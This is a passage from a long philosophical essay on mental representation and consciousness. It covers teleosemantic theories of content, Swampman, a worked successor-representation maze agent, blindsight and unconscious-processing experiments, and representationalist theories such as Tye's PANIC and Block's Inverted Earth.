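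The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske looked for this standard in function and history. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts helped animals survive and reproduce by pumping it. A heart that can't pump still has this function but fails to perform it. If representations also have functions, they can fail similarly, and misrepresentation is one such failure.

In Dretske's version, a state must first indicate something by reliably occurring only when a certain condition holds. Suppose a state in a rat's brain occurs only at the third junction of a maze, where a left turn leads to food. Learning connects the state to the left turn because the state indicates that junction. This gives the state the function of indicating the junction. If a similar junction in another maze later triggers the state, it misrepresents the rat's location, and the rat turns left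 by mistake.

Millikan starts from a representation's consumer, the process that uses it. The representation's content is the condition that had to hold for the consumer to succeed in the way that explains why the consumer exists. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. The slap means danger because diving helped their ancestors only when there was danger. It would still mean danger if most slaps were false alarms. Reliable indication matters less on this view than on Dretske's, so the view suits warning signals. As Baker and colleagues point out, it may be useful for an animal to represent a predator as nearby much too often, because running from nothing does far less harm than failing to run from a predator.

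Appealing to function allows for error but doesn't always settle what counts as an error, because the two accounts can disagree about what a state represents. Frogs reportedly strike at cardboard cutouts shaped and moving roughly like worms. On Millikan's account, the frog's state represents food, since swallowing cardboard never helped a frog, so the strike is a mistake. On an account that appeals to what the state indicated, it may represent only a worm-shaped thing moving in a certain way, in which case the state is correct even though the frog gets no food. Baker and colleagues note that researchers still debate what these states represent, decades after discovering the part of the brain involved.

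The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes how the same approach applies to concepts. On this approach, a person's concept refers to birds, for example, because natural selection or learning established a pattern of behaviour that involves the concept, and dealing with birds stabilised that pattern. This is one way to complete Harnad's account of grounding, which did not explain what makes some responses errors.

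### Correspondences that do some work

A further problem with maps is that correspondences are very easy to find. Four spoons can have the same structure as a four-word dictionary if someone picks the right relation among the spoons. In Guest and Martin's example, people keep knives closer to forks than to bedsheets, but finding the same arrangement in the brain would mean very little.

Nicholas Shea argues in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) that a correspondence helps to determine content only if the system exploits it. Later processing must be sensitive to a relation among the internal states, and the match between that relation and one in the world must help explain how the system achieves its functions. Suppose a rat plans a route by letting activity spread from the place cells for its present location to those that usually fire next, until it reaches the cells for the goal,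 and then takes the path with the fewest steps. This works only if cells that fire in succession stand for adjacent places. The order of firing would then be part of a map that the rat uses. If nothing in the brain responded to the order, the correspondence would still exist, but only a scientist could use it.

An animal can use a map in this sense before its behaviour shows it. According to Tolman's interpretation, the third group of rats had a map of the maze on day 10, when they were still entering blind alleys. Baker and colleagues allow for this, since a state can change what the animal remembers and affect its behaviour only later.

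### Swampman

If content depends on history, two physically identical creatures can differ in what they represent. Donald Davidson imagined an extreme case in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, goes to Davidson's house and seems to greet his friends. Davidson held that Swampman can't recognise those friends, since he has never met them, and that he means nothing by the sounds he makes.

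Millikan and Dretske accept that Swampman has no beliefs at first. Many philosophers think this is a good reason to reject their theories, because Swampman's brain would guide his movements exactly as Davidson's would have done. It would be natural to explain how he found the house by saying that he has a map of the town in his head. Millikan replies that her theory is about a kind of thing in the actual world, and that an imaginary coincidence can't refute it, just as a liquid that merely looked like water wouldn't refute the claim that water is H₂O. This is a fair reply if the aim is to explain how animals came to have representations, but it is weaker if we want to explain how an inner state guides behaviour now, because Swampman's states seem to do that just as well.

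Shea's theory lessens the problem. It gives functions to outcomes that natural selection or learning has stabilised, and to outcomes that have helped the individual survive. Swampman's internal states would have no content in the first instant but could start to acquire it soon after. Once his accidental map has helped him find food a few times, that short history explains why he relies on it.

The case is harder when it concerns experience. In *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995), Dretske argued that experiences are representations whose functions come from evolution, and he accepted that Swampman therefore has no experiences. On this view, if Swampman touched a hot pan, he would pull his hand away and cry out, but it wouldn't hurt. Many people who would accept that Swampman's first thoughts are meaningless can't believe this. They have to deny either that pain consists in representing something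 or that what a state represents depends on its history.

### Who reads the map?

An ordinary map is useful only to someone who can read it. Guest and Martin argue that neuroscientists who explain navigation by a map in the brain don't account for who or what reads it. If the reader is a little person in the head, that person's intelligence needs explaining too, perhaps by another map with another reader. Their title comes from Dretske's remark that a recipe for cake can't list a cake among its ingredients, not even a small one. They think that in practice the reader is the scientist, who chooses the landmarks, finds brain activity that correlates with them, interprets the activity as a map, and then uses that map to explain what the animal does.

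They also argue that such a map is inert, because it specifies neither a mechanism nor a function. "Cognitive map" is often just another name for the ability to navigate, or for whatever the hippocampus contains, so it explains neither. A correlation also doesn't show that anything is being represented. The temperature and dampness of a brick in an outside wall correlate with the weather, but few people would conclude that the brick represents the weather.

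This is a good objection to studies that only find a map-like pattern, but it applies less well to accounts that require the system to use the pattern. The brick carries information about the weather, but nothing in the wall uses that information. The reader of a representation can be a process with no understanding of its own, as in Egan's adding machine. Guest and Martin themselves leave room for map-like representations if theorists specify the internal states that carry the content and the operations on those states, and avoid the regress. They quote two requirements that other researchers have set for a useful map: a mechanism that connects positions on the map to things the animal can perceive, and a mechanism for planning a route. They believe nobody has found either.

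### An agent in a maze

A very small artificial agent shows what meeting the second requirement would take. Its maze is like Spence and Lippitt's. The left arm leads from a junction to a box of food, the right arm leads to a box of water, and each trial ends when the agent reaches a box. The maze therefore has five states: the junction, the two arms and the two boxes.

The agent's map is a successor representation, an idea that the neuroscientist Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. It is a table, M, with an entry for every pair of states. M(s,s′) is the expected discounted number of future visits to s′ from s. "Discounted" means that later visits count for less. With a discount of 0.9, being in a state now counts as 1, reaching it one step later as 0.9 and reaching it two steps later as 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. If the agent explores by turning left half the time, the three rows that matter are these:

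| From | Junction | Left arm | Right arm | Food box | Water box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| Left arm | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Right arm | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |

The agent can learn the table by walking about. Each state starts with 1 in its own column and 0 in the others. After a step from s to a next state n, the agent adjusts every entry in the row for s by the rule

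M(s,s′) ← M(s,s′) + α[1(s = s′) + 0.9 M(n,s′) − M(s,s′)].

The term 1(s = s′) is 1 when the two states are the same and 0 otherwise. The learning rate, α, sets how far the entry moves towards its new estimate. If α is 0.5, the entry for food in the left arm's row goes from 0 to 0.45 the first time the agent steps from the left arm into the food box. It goes to 0.675 the second time and approaches 0.9 with further visits. The rule has no term for reward, so the agent can learn the whole table while it is neither hungry nor thirsty, as Spence and Lippitt's rats seem to have learned their maze.

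The agent keeps a separate record, R, of how rewarding each state is at the moment. Only the boxes matter here, so we can write R as a pair, with food first. Hunger sets R to (1,0) and thirst sets it to (0,1). The value of a state, V(s), is the sum over all s′ of M(s,s′)R(s′). When the agent is hungry, the left arm is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 0.9 and the right arm is worth 0 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0, so the agent compares them at the junction and goes left. When it is thirsty, the same sums give 0 for the left arm and 0.9 for the right, so it goes right.

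The arm values have changed from (0.9, 0) to (0, 0.9) and the choice has flipped, although no entry in M has changed. An agent with only habits couldn't do this. If it had learned while hungry to assign 0.9 to the left turn and 0 to the right, it would keep turning left when it became thirsty, until enough disappointing trials had weakened the habit.

The map can also be wrong. If someone swaps the boxes overnight, M still has 0.9 for food in the left arm's row, so the hungry agent goes left and ends up at the water. The entry misrepresents where the arm leads. Its function is to match the layout of the maze, because learning adjusted it to do so and the agent's choices depend on the match. This satisfies Shea's requirement without a reader, since the agent only multiplies, adds and compares two numbers.

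Guest and Martin could still object that the example assumes the agent can tell which of the five states it is in, which is the hard part for a rat and the first of their two requirements. They also warn against inferring that a theory is true because a program based on it works, and nothing about the agent shows that rats solve mazes this way. There is some independent reason to think they might. In 2017 Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman proposed that place cells encode something like a successor representation. This would explain why the region where a place cell fires tends to stretch backwards along a path that a rat often runs, because the cell would also respond to places from which the rat will soon reach the original region.

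### Memory and replay

So far, the agent's only memory is the table, which blends all its past steps. We can also have it store individual steps, such as "from the left arm to the food box". When it pauses, it can replay a stored step, which means applying the learning rule to that step again without moving. This lets it keep learning from a single walk, but it has to choose which steps to replay.

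In 2018 the neuroscientists Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw proposed that the best memory to replay is the one with the highest product of gain and need. Gain is the extra reward the agent can expect because the replay improves its choice at some place. Need is the expected discounted number of future visits to that place, which the agent can read from the successor representation. Mattar and Daw applied the rule to stored values of actions, but it can also guide updates to a map.

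Suppose the agent is hungry and has stored its steps, but the arms' entries for the boxes are still 0. Both arms then have a value of 0, so the agent would choose between them at random. For simplicity, let α be 1 during replay. Replaying the step from the left arm to the food box raises the left arm's value to 0.9. Always going left is now worth 0.9 and choosing at random is worth 0.45, so the gain is 0.45. The agent is already at the junction, so the need is 1 and the priority is 0.45 × 1 = 0.45. If a replay had the same gain at a junction ten steps away that the agent was sure to reach, the need would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and the priority would be about 0.16. Replaying a step that wouldn't change any choice has no gain, so its priority is 0 however often the agent will be there.

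Mattar and Daw compared their model with recordings from rats, in which place cells often fire in rapid sequences while the animal rests. Some sequences run forwards along a path the rat may be about to take, and others run backwards from a place where it has just found food. In the model, need tends to produce the forward sequences, because the animal will soon visit the places just ahead. Gain tends to produce the backward ones, because information about food is most useful for choices at the places that lead to it.

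### Five links in a few lines of code

The agent now has all five links. M predicts where it will go, and the stored steps are its memory. Replay prioritizes some items over others, which is all that salience means here, though that is much less than what happens when a burn interrupts a conversation. Hunger or thirst determines what has value, and the resulting values determine which way the agent turns.

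This supports the first claim, that a representation with the five links is more than a definition. Someone could copy the table onto a card and fix it to the wall at the junction. A person could use the card to find the food, but the agent's hunger would have no effect on the card. In the agent, the rest of the system uses the same numbers to choose which way to turn, and new experience corrects them.

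It is much harder to believe that any of these states is felt. The whole map has twenty-five entries, and someone could carry out every step with pencil and paper. Hardly anyone would say that setting R to (0,1) makes the agent feel thirsty, or that there is something it is like to have 0.9 in one column instead of another. This doesn't prove that the agent feels nothing, since nobody has an independent test for experience. But the second claim, as it stands, implies that the agent does have experiences, because under that claim the five links are enough for experience.

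A defender could accept this and say that the agent has some extremely faint experience, or could say that the agent is too simple to have any. A maze with a thousand states would need a table with a million entries, but each entry would work just as it does in the small maze, so it isn't obvious why size should matter. If the agent lacks something else, such as a living body or a representation of its own states, then the five links are not enough, and the second claim is false as stated.

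## Can a representation guide prediction, memory, attention, value and action without being felt?

Unlike the maze agent, people can report what they feel. If someone had an internal state with all five links and sincerely reported feeling nothing, that would be much better evidence against the second claim than the agent is. Researchers have looked for such states in patients with brain damage, in volunteers shown pictures too faint or brief to notice, and in people who are asleep or under anaesthesia. Most of these experiments test only one or two of the links.

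### Behaviour: walking around unseen obstacles

Most signals from the eyes enter the cortex through the primary visual cortex. Someone who loses part of this region goes blind in the matching part of the visual field. In the 1970s the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz and others found that some of these patients could still locate things in the blind part, or tell an X from an O, if they agreed to guess. This ability is called blindsight. Block's imaginary patient has an idealised form of it that needs no prompting.

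A man called TN lost the primary visual cortex on both sides in two strokes, 36 days apart, when he was 52. According to *Looming sensitive cortical regions without V1 input*, researchers showed him small white circles, some of them flickering, at 64 positions on a screen, and he could not report any. Yet *Intact navigation skills after bilateral loss of striate cortex* (2008), by Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues, describes him walking the whole length of a corridor and turning to pass the barriers they had put along it. The survey *Unconscious knowledge* finds such a walk more interesting than correct guesses in a laboratory, because nobody makes the patient choose between set answers. However, *Neural correlates of body and face perception following bilateral destruction* notes that TN normally uses a stick and needs someone to guide him.

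The patient DF shows a different gap between what a person can do and what they can report. After carbon monoxide poisoning damaged her brain, she could see colours and textures but couldn't recognise shapes or say which way a line was tilted. In 1991 Melvyn Goodale, David Milner and colleagues showed her a slot set at different angles. She did very badly when they asked her to turn a card in her hand to match the slot, but when they asked her to post the card through it, she turned the card to the right angle on the way, nearly as well as healthy people did.

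DF is a weaker case than TN because she sees a good deal. She may have had some experience of the slot's angle that could guide her hand but not her judgement. Thomas Schenk also reported in 2012 that she stopped fitting her grip to the size of objects when she couldn't touch them at the end of the reach, so some of her skill may depend on touch.

### Why it is hard to prove that a state is unfelt

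The evidence that TN saw nothing is his own report. But people don't report everything they experience. Someone who notices a faint flicker may say they saw nothing, because it hardly seemed to count as seeing. Psychologists call this the criterion problem and describe it with signal detection theory.

Suppose a person's visual system produces a signal on every trial of an experiment, and its strength varies at random. It averages 0 when there is no stimulus and 2 when there is one, in units of its standard deviation. The distance between the averages is the person's sensitivity, d′, so here d′ is 2. The person answers "yes, there was something" only when the signal is above their criterion, c, which we measure from 1, the midpoint between the two averages. An unbiased person has a c of 0 and says yes whenever the signal is above 1, while a very cautious person with a c of 2 says yes only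 when it is above 3.

The cautious person will report only about 16 per cent of the stimuli. If the experimenter instead presents a stimulus in one of two intervals and asks which interval contained it, the person can pick the one with the stronger signal and will be right about 92 per cent of the time. They would look like someone with blindsight, although the same signal produced both results.

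In *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021), the philosopher Ian Phillips argues that patients with blindsight have conscious vision in the blind field, but that it is so poor and so unlike ordinary sight that they don't acknowledge it. His main example is GY, who lost nearly all of the primary visual cortex in his left hemisphere after a traffic accident at the age of eight. The psychologists Azzopardi and Cowey measured GY's criterion, which is his bias toward one answer over the other. It was about 2 when he had to say yes or no, but about 0 when he had to choose between two intervals.

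Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, reply with an experiment by Persaud and colleagues, who showed GY weaker stimuli on his good side so that he could tell them apart equally well on both sides. He reported awareness on 43 per cent of trials on the good side and 3 per cent on the blind side. He was just as willing to bet money on his answers on the blind side, so he wasn't being cautious about everything. But his high bets there matched his correct answers less closely, so he apparently knew that he was doing well overall but not which answers were right.

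Phillips answers that people can score equally while having different experiences. A colour-blind person can tell from its position that a traffic light is red, and someone with DF's condition can tell from its colour. GY could likewise be using odd experiences on his blind side that he is reluctant to call awareness. Michel and Lau think this is ad hoc unless Phillips can say what else these experiences do. They also point out that people can learn to use very unusual sensations, whereas GY still couldn't tell his good answers from his bad ones after years of such studies.

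The two sides also disagree about a result for static stimuli. Azzopardi and Cowey found that GY was better at choosing between intervals than his sensitivity in the yes-or-no task predicted, even after they allowed for his criterion. This suggests that he could use some information to guess but not to detect. Phillips replies that GY's criterion may have wavered from trial to trial, which would make his yes-or-no sensitivity look lower than it was. But the discrepancy did not occur with moving stimuli, and Michel and Lau ask why his criterion should waver only for static ones. They suggest that GY sometimes experiences movement, which helps him keep a steady criterion, but doesn't experience the static stimuli at all. So Phillips's account works well for movement, and the dispute is about faint, static stimuli.

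Michel and Lau's most important point is that a criterion can be part of perception. Brain cells that respond to elephants sometimes fire when no elephant is present, yet nobody has faint experiences of elephants because of it. The brain may therefore have a threshold for experience as well as the one that governs what a person says. Signal detection theory doesn't distinguish the two. If GY's signals fall below the perceptual threshold, they are unfelt even though his d′ is well above zero. This seems right, so measuring d′ and c isn't enough to establish whether his signals are felt.

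Michel and Lau accept that some patients have a vague sense that something has happened, but no one could tell from that alone whether a line is vertical or horizontal, so it wouldn't explain a patient's success at judging which. Another of Weiskrantz's patients, DB, sometimes did better when the experimenters removed every trace of acknowledged experience. *Functional blindsight and its diagnosis* describes a patient, JK, whose remaining conscious experiences get in the way of his movements. If experience guided these patients, we would expect more of it to help, although a defender of Phillips could say that a misleading experience is still an experience.

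In 2025 Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues, in *Studying unconscious processing*, recommended ways to improve such experiments, including collecting people's reports alongside objective measures of performance. Phillips, in *Better methods won't achieve consensus in consciousness science*, welcomes most of the advice but doubts that it will produce agreement. The two sides already agree on what GY says and does, but disagree about what this implies for his experience. Phillips also argues, in *Scepticism about Unconscious Perception is the Default Hypothesis* (2021), that we should assume perception is conscious until someone shows otherwise.

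TN said he saw nothing at any position on the screen, and the simplest explanation is that he had no visual experience. If we trust his word, his walk is good evidence that an unfelt representation can guide behaviour.

### Salience: attention on the blind side

In one standard test of attention, an arrow or a flash indicates where a target will probably appear, and people respond faster to targets in that place. In 1999 Robert Kentridge, Charles Heywood and Weiskrantz found that cues on GY's blind side sped up his responses to targets there. The cues worked even when a cue in one place meant that the target would probably appear in another. A sudden change tends to draw attention to its own location, but that can't explain this result. The indirect cues worked whether or not he reported any awareness of them.

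Kentridge and his colleagues concluded that selecting information by attention and becoming conscious of it are different processes. However, their evidence comes from one man, GY, and anyone who thinks he has faint experiences will say that he faintly experienced the cue that directed his attention.

Experiments on monkeys with similar brain damage provide similar evidence. The review *Implicit Selective Attention* describes monkeys that had learned to use certain visual signals to find a target area and could still do so when the signals appeared in the part of the visual field affected by the damage. The review suggests that stimuli there may attract attention at an early stage of processing, though monkeys can't tell us what they see.

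So a representation can probably get priority in processing without an experience that the person acknowledges. We wouldn't expect an unfelt representation to interrupt a conversation as a burn does, since it would be odd to call the conversation interrupted if the speaker noticed nothing.

### Memory: learning without remembering

The best-known evidence about unconscious memory comes from amnesia. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus from both sides of a patient's brain. The patient, known as HM, could afterwards form almost no new memories of events. The psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to trace the outline of a star while watching his hand in a mirror, which most people find difficult at first. HM practised ten times a day for three days. His errors fell steeply and he kept the improvement overnight, but each day he did not remember doing the task before.

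Amnesic patients can also show priming, in which encountering something once makes it easier to process or produce later. In 1984 Peter Graf, Larry Squire and George Mandler showed patients a list of words and later gave them the first three letters of each, such as "mot" for "motel". When asked for the first word that came to mind, the patients produced words from the list as often as healthy people did. They did much worse than healthy people when asked to use the same letters to recall the list.

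These results are very secure, and few people doubt that HM really failed to remember practising. He lacked the experience of remembering, but he saw the star and felt his hand move, and the other patients read the words on the list. They were also conscious of the word "motel" when it came to mind later. Amnesia therefore shows that a trace of a past experience can affect behaviour without any feeling of recollection, but not that something a person never experienced can leave such a trace.

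TN was a suitable person for testing that. *Audiovisual Association Learning in the Absence of Primary Visual Cortex* describes an experiment on whether he would learn to associate a sound with a disk he couldn't see. The disk grew or shrank over one second while the sound grew louder. He reportedly learned the association when the disk was red but not when it was purple, a colour that has little effect on the visual pathways that bypass the primary visual cortex. This is the kind of evidence needed for the second claim, although it comes from a single patient and an association much simpler than the layout of a maze.

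### Valuation: unseen symbols and unseen faces

The most impressive evidence for unconscious valuation came from Pessiglione, Petrovic and colleagues (2008), in *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*. They flashed abstract symbols at 20 volunteers for 33 or 50 milliseconds, between two patterned images (masks) that made them very hard to see. After each symbol, the volunteer chose between a safe response and a risky one. Depending on the symbol, the risky response won a pound, lost a pound or made no difference. The researchers told the volunteers to follow their intuition.

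By the end, the volunteers made the correct choice 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and had won £7.50 on average. When they later saw the symbols without masks, they preferred the ones that had brought rewards to those that had brought losses, although they recognised none of them. Yet in a separate test they couldn't tell whether two masked symbols were the same or different. They were right 48 per cent of the time, and their average d′ was 0.08.

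The researchers also modelled the learning with a rule much like the maze agent's, except that it directly adjusts the value of each symbol in proportion to the prediction error, which is the difference between that value and the outcome. Brain scans showed that activity in the ventral striatum, a deep brain region involved in reward, rose and fell with both the values and the prediction errors. The volunteers seemed to learn what the symbols were worth without ever seeing them.

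Skora, Livermore and colleagues (2023) later tried to replicate the effect in *Feasibility of unconscious instrumental conditioning* and couldn't find it. Theirs was a registered replication, meaning that a journal approved the methods before they collected any data. They followed the original design and used statistics that can support the absence of an effect as well as its presence. FORRT's atlas of replications, in its entry on *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*, lists the attempt as a failure and quotes its finding of "evidence for absence of unconscious learning".

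Skora, Scott and Jocham (2024), in *Stimulus awareness is necessary for both instrumental learning and instrumental responding*, then tested whether people could use an unseen symbol if they already knew its value. In one condition, participants first learned about two clearly visible symbols (d′ = 2.90). When the same symbols reappeared behind masks, participants chose no better than chance. In the other condition, the symbols were masked from the start, and participants showed no sign of learning (d′ = 0.03). Höhmann, Jocham and Skora (2025), in *Habitual control of instrumental behaviour requires conscious stimulus perception*, tested habits, which many people assume run without awareness. Participants made 400 practice choices to take or pass symbols that stood for ice creams. When the researchers then changed which ice creams were valuable, participants made mistakes out of habit with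 visible symbols. With masked symbols, the 75 participants in the final analysis did no better than chance and showed no bias towards their habits.

Skora and her colleagues conclude that choosing actions for their rewards requires awareness, but their results don't quite establish this. A mask keeps a symbol out of awareness but also weakens its signal, so the weak signal might explain the failures. In the 2024 experiment, the researchers also excluded every trial on which someone correctly said whether a symbol was symmetrical and had any confidence in the answer, even a hunch. They wanted to be sure that the remaining trials were unconscious, but they may also have removed the trials with the strongest unconscious signals. Michel warns of this sort of problem in *How (not) to underestimate unconscious perception*, arguing that many procedures set too strict a standard for classifying perception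 as unconscious.

Things that already matter to people, such as facial expressions, may influence behavior without any new learning. In 2005 Piotr Winkielman, Kent Berridge and Julia Wilbarger asked volunteers to say whether faces were male or female. Just before each face, a happy, angry or neutral expression appeared for 16 milliseconds, too briefly for people to notice. The volunteers could then pour themselves a fruit drink. Thirsty people poured and drank more after happy faces than after angry ones, although their mood ratings didn't differ. Winkielman and Berridge describe this as unconscious emotion, because the faces apparently changed how attractive the drink was without producing a feeling.

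The groups were small, and a mood questionnaire may miss a slight or brief feeling, so the criterion problem arises for emotions too. The volunteers also consciously experienced their thirst and the taste of the drink, so the unseen faces at most changed the value of something they were conscious of. The evidence that people can learn the value of something they never consciously see is now weak, and the case for unfelt representation has weakened more for valuation than for the other functions.

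### Prediction: surprise in a sleeping brain

When someone hears the same tone several times and then a different one, their brain responds more strongly to the new tone, even during sleep. The brain may have expected the old tone, or the cells that respond to the old tone may have tired while the others are fresh. To tell these explanations apart, researchers play many short series of five tones in which the last tone usually differs from the other four. After a while, listeners expect the change, so a fifth identical tone is a surprise, and tired cells can't explain a stronger response to it.

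Mélanie Strauss and colleagues reported in 2015 that this response to a broken pattern disappeared when people fell asleep. The brain still responded to a change of tone, but the response lacked the part the researchers attributed to prediction error. They concluded that the sleeping brain still gets used to sounds but largely stops predicting them.

Recordings from inside the brain have given a different result for anaesthesia. For a 2025 preprint, Kalman Katlowitz and colleagues recorded from cells in the hippocampus of anaesthetised patients. The cells responded differently to an odd tone among identical ones, and the difference grew over about ten minutes, as if the patients were learning the pattern. When the researchers played recorded speech, the activity also carried some information about upcoming words.

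This is the most direct evidence of unfelt prediction, but it has two weaknesses. The researchers could decode information about the next word, but they didn't show that the brain uses it, which is Baker and colleagues' strictest condition. Anaesthesia also doesn't guarantee that a person feels nothing. Some patients report dreams afterwards, and some can squeeze a hand on request during an operation if a cuff on the arm has kept out the drug that paralyses the muscles. Simple expectations can plausibly form without experience, but the evidence that they do so during sleep is poor.

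### All five links together

Nobody seems to have shown all five links in a single unfelt representation. Pessiglione and colleagues would have come closest if their result had held up. Their volunteers' representation of an unseen symbol would have left a trace in memory, gained a value, created an expectation that outcomes could violate, and changed what the volunteers chose. The experiment didn't test the remaining link, salience, which is whether the symbols attracted attention.

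TN shows several of these links, but in different representations. He steered around barriers, associated a disk with a sound, and told facial expressions apart at better than chance. No one has shown, for example, that his representation of a barrier also acquires a value, or that he remembers the next day where the barrier stood.

A monkey called Helen may have had representations that did more of this without being felt. Weiskrantz removed her primary visual cortex in the 1960s, and at first she seemed completely blind. His student Nicholas Humphrey began playing with her and offering her treats for using her eyes. He recalls in *Phenomenal consciousness* that seven years later she was running around an arena full of obstacles and picking peanuts off the floor. Her representation of a peanut presumably drew her attention, marked the peanut as good, and led her to expect food. But she couldn't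 tell anyone whether she also experienced seeing it.

These experiments therefore don't refute the second claim, because it concerns a representation that has all five links at once. They count more heavily against the simpler claim that any one link is enough for experience. If TN felt nothing when he stepped round a barrier, then guiding behaviour isn't enough. Someone who defends the second claim must say that the links produce an experience only in combination, and should explain why.

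They could try to defend the simpler claim by saying that TN's state had a visual quality he wasn't aware of. Coleman (2022), in *Intentionality, Qualia, and the Stream of Unconsciousness*, argues that such qualities can exist unconsciously, and compares them to the colours on a reel of film when the projector is off. Even if Coleman is right, TN's state would not be an experience in the sense that matters here, because there would be nothing it was like for him to have it.

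The lack of a counterexample doesn't support the second claim much either. Masking, brain damage and anaesthesia all interfere with representations in ways that could break the links directly. A signal too weak to reach the systems for memory and value will lack those links whether or not they have anything to do with experience. People are also more likely to be able to report a representation that has more of the links, and researchers normally take a report as a sign of experience. This connection is not a coincidence according to some theories, which explain experience by access or by a system's representation of its own states.

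A sceptic like Phillips could reject almost any counterexample that relies on a person's choices. An unseen symbol can affect those choices only by making a difference to behaviour, which d′ measures. Pessiglione and colleagues' volunteers had a d′ of 0.08 when they compared masked symbols, which the researchers took as evidence that the volunteers saw nothing. But Skora and colleagues estimate that the volunteers' choices for money corresponded to a d′ of about 0.7, which a sceptic could take as evidence that they saw a little.

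## Does a representation become an experience when it is available for thought and action?

TN's representation of a barrier guided his walking, but he had nothing to report and presumably no belief about where the barrier was. On several theories, this is why he felt nothing, because a representation becomes an experience when its owner can use it widely enough, above all in forming beliefs and deciding what to do. Some philosophers reached this idea by asking what people find when they examine their own experience, and brain scientists reached a similar one by comparing brain activity when people notice a stimulus and when they miss it.

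### Seeing through experience

Harman (1990), in *The Intrinsic Quality of Experience*, described a woman called Eloise looking at a tree. She experiences all the colours as features of the tree and its surroundings, and none as features of her experience. Harman invited readers to look at a tree and try to turn their attention to their experience of it, and predicted that they would find only more features of the tree, including how it looks from where they stand. Philosophers call this the transparency of experience, because people seem to look straight through their experiences at the world.

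Transparency suggests that when someone sees a tomato, the red they are aware of is just the colour their experience represents the tomato as having. First-order representationalism extends this idea to sensory experience in general. On this view, how an experience feels depends on what it represents about the world or the body. "First-order" means that the system doesn't also have to represent its own states.

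The theory offers a solution to an old puzzle about what someone is aware of when a flash bulb leaves them with a green after-image, though nothing in the room or in their head is green. Representationalists say the experience represents a green patch in the room and is wrong, much as a belief in a mythical god is wrong. On this view there is no green thing, so the after-image doesn't show that the person is aware of something non-physical.

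Transparency proves all this only with two further premises, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. People must be able to find any other relevant features of their experiences by looking inward, and they must never find any, however hard they look. Critics offer counterexamples such as blurred vision. Someone who takes off their glasses doesn't think the page has become fuzzy, so the blur seems to belong to the experience. The philosopher Michael Tye answers that this blur is missing information. When we see a sharp page without glasses, vision doesn't specify exactly where the edges lie, whereas it represents the edges in a blurry painting as smeared and shows where the smears are.

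Pain is harder to explain this way. Morphine can remove the awfulness of a headache while leaving the throbbing, so the awfulness doesn't seem to be part of what the pain represents about the head. William Lycan, another representationalist, accepts this and explains the awfulness by what the pain does, such as distracting people and making them want it to stop. If he is right, how a pain feels depends partly on valuation and salience, as well as on what the pain represents.

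### What "poised" adds

Even a word on a chart can represent damage, so representationalists have to say which representations are felt. Dretske thought that representations get their content from their functions, and he used those functions to distinguish experience from thought. Skokowski, in *Review of Naturalizing the Mind*, explains the distinction with a speedometer that has no numbers on its dial. The needle already indicates the car's speed, and once someone adds the numbers, a driver can use it to keep to a speed limit. On Dretske's view, evolution gave the senses the function of indicating things like colours and shapes, and the states that do this are experiences. Learning then calibrates these states, as the numbers calibrate the dial, to produce thought. A child seeing a tree for the first time has the same experience as an adult standing in the same place, but only the adult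 believes that it is a tree.

However, not everything the senses represent is felt. Early stages of vision may detect "zero-crossings", which are mathematical features of the pattern of light that help to locate edges. These detectors would be as much a product of evolution as colour vision, yet nobody knows what a zero-crossing looks like. Dretske thinks this is because learning can't turn these states into beliefs. He therefore requires experiences to be at least capable of supplying beliefs, and Skokowski agrees.

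Tye makes this requirement explicit in his theory, known as PANIC. According to a report by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, the theory is that a state is an experience if its content is poised, abstract, nonconceptual and intentional.

- Poised: the content is ready to affect beliefs and desires directly, as the sight of an apple can change what someone believes is in the kitchen.
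- Abstract: it concerns general features, such as being red and round, and not particular objects, because someone can hallucinate an apple when there is none.
- Nonconceptual: it can be more detailed than the person's concepts. People can distinguish shades of red side by side without having a separate concept for each.
- Intentional: it represents something. This is a technical use of the word and has nothing to do with intending to act.

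The doctor who reads about a burn on a chart feels no pain in her hand because her thought is conceptual. Zero-crossings fail the test because they aren't poised. Tye explains blindsight similarly. Information from the blind field reaches the systems that control a patient's guesses, but the patient doesn't believe the guesses, so the information isn't poised in the right way. Being poised therefore requires more than being used, since TN's brain also used its representation of the barrier.

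Open Philanthropy's report asks what Tye means by a belief, if a patient's guesses don't count but other weakly held impressions do. This gap is serious because, on his theory, whether a state is felt depends on the answer. Being poised is also only a disposition. Two states might carry the same detailed content about a burnt palm and differ only in what they would do if the occasion arose, and it isn't obvious why only one of them should hurt. A defender can reply that hurting is having poised content of this kind, just as water is H₂O. That could be true, but chemists had a great deal of evidence about water, while the cases that would provide such evidence here, such as blindsight, are disputed.

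### Inverted Earth

Block (1990), in *Inverted Earth*, tried to show that two experiences can feel the same but represent different things. He imagined a planet like Earth but with the colours reversed, so its sky is yellow. Its inhabitants' colour words are reversed too, so they call their yellow sky "blue". Scientists drug someone on Earth, put colour-reversing lenses in his eyes, change the colour of his skin and take him there. The lenses cancel out the reversed colours, so when he wakes up the sky looks the same as it always did.

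At first, he is mistaken when he calls the sky "blue". But he lives among people who use "blue" for yellow, and after enough years he will mean yellow by it too. Block argues that the content of his visual experiences will change in the same way, because they now depend on yellow skies. Yet the sky has looked the same to him all along. If Block is right, how it looks can't consist in what his experience represents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inverted Qualia*, Block credits the example to Harman, the philosopher who argued for transparency.

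Dretske, Tye and Lycan have all defended the reply that how an experience feels depends partly on the world outside the head. On this view, if the content of the traveller's experience changed from blue to yellow, the way the sky looked to him changed too. A defender can add that he wouldn't notice, because the content of his memories would also have changed. This reply is about as hard to believe as Dretske's view that a burn wouldn't hurt Swampman.

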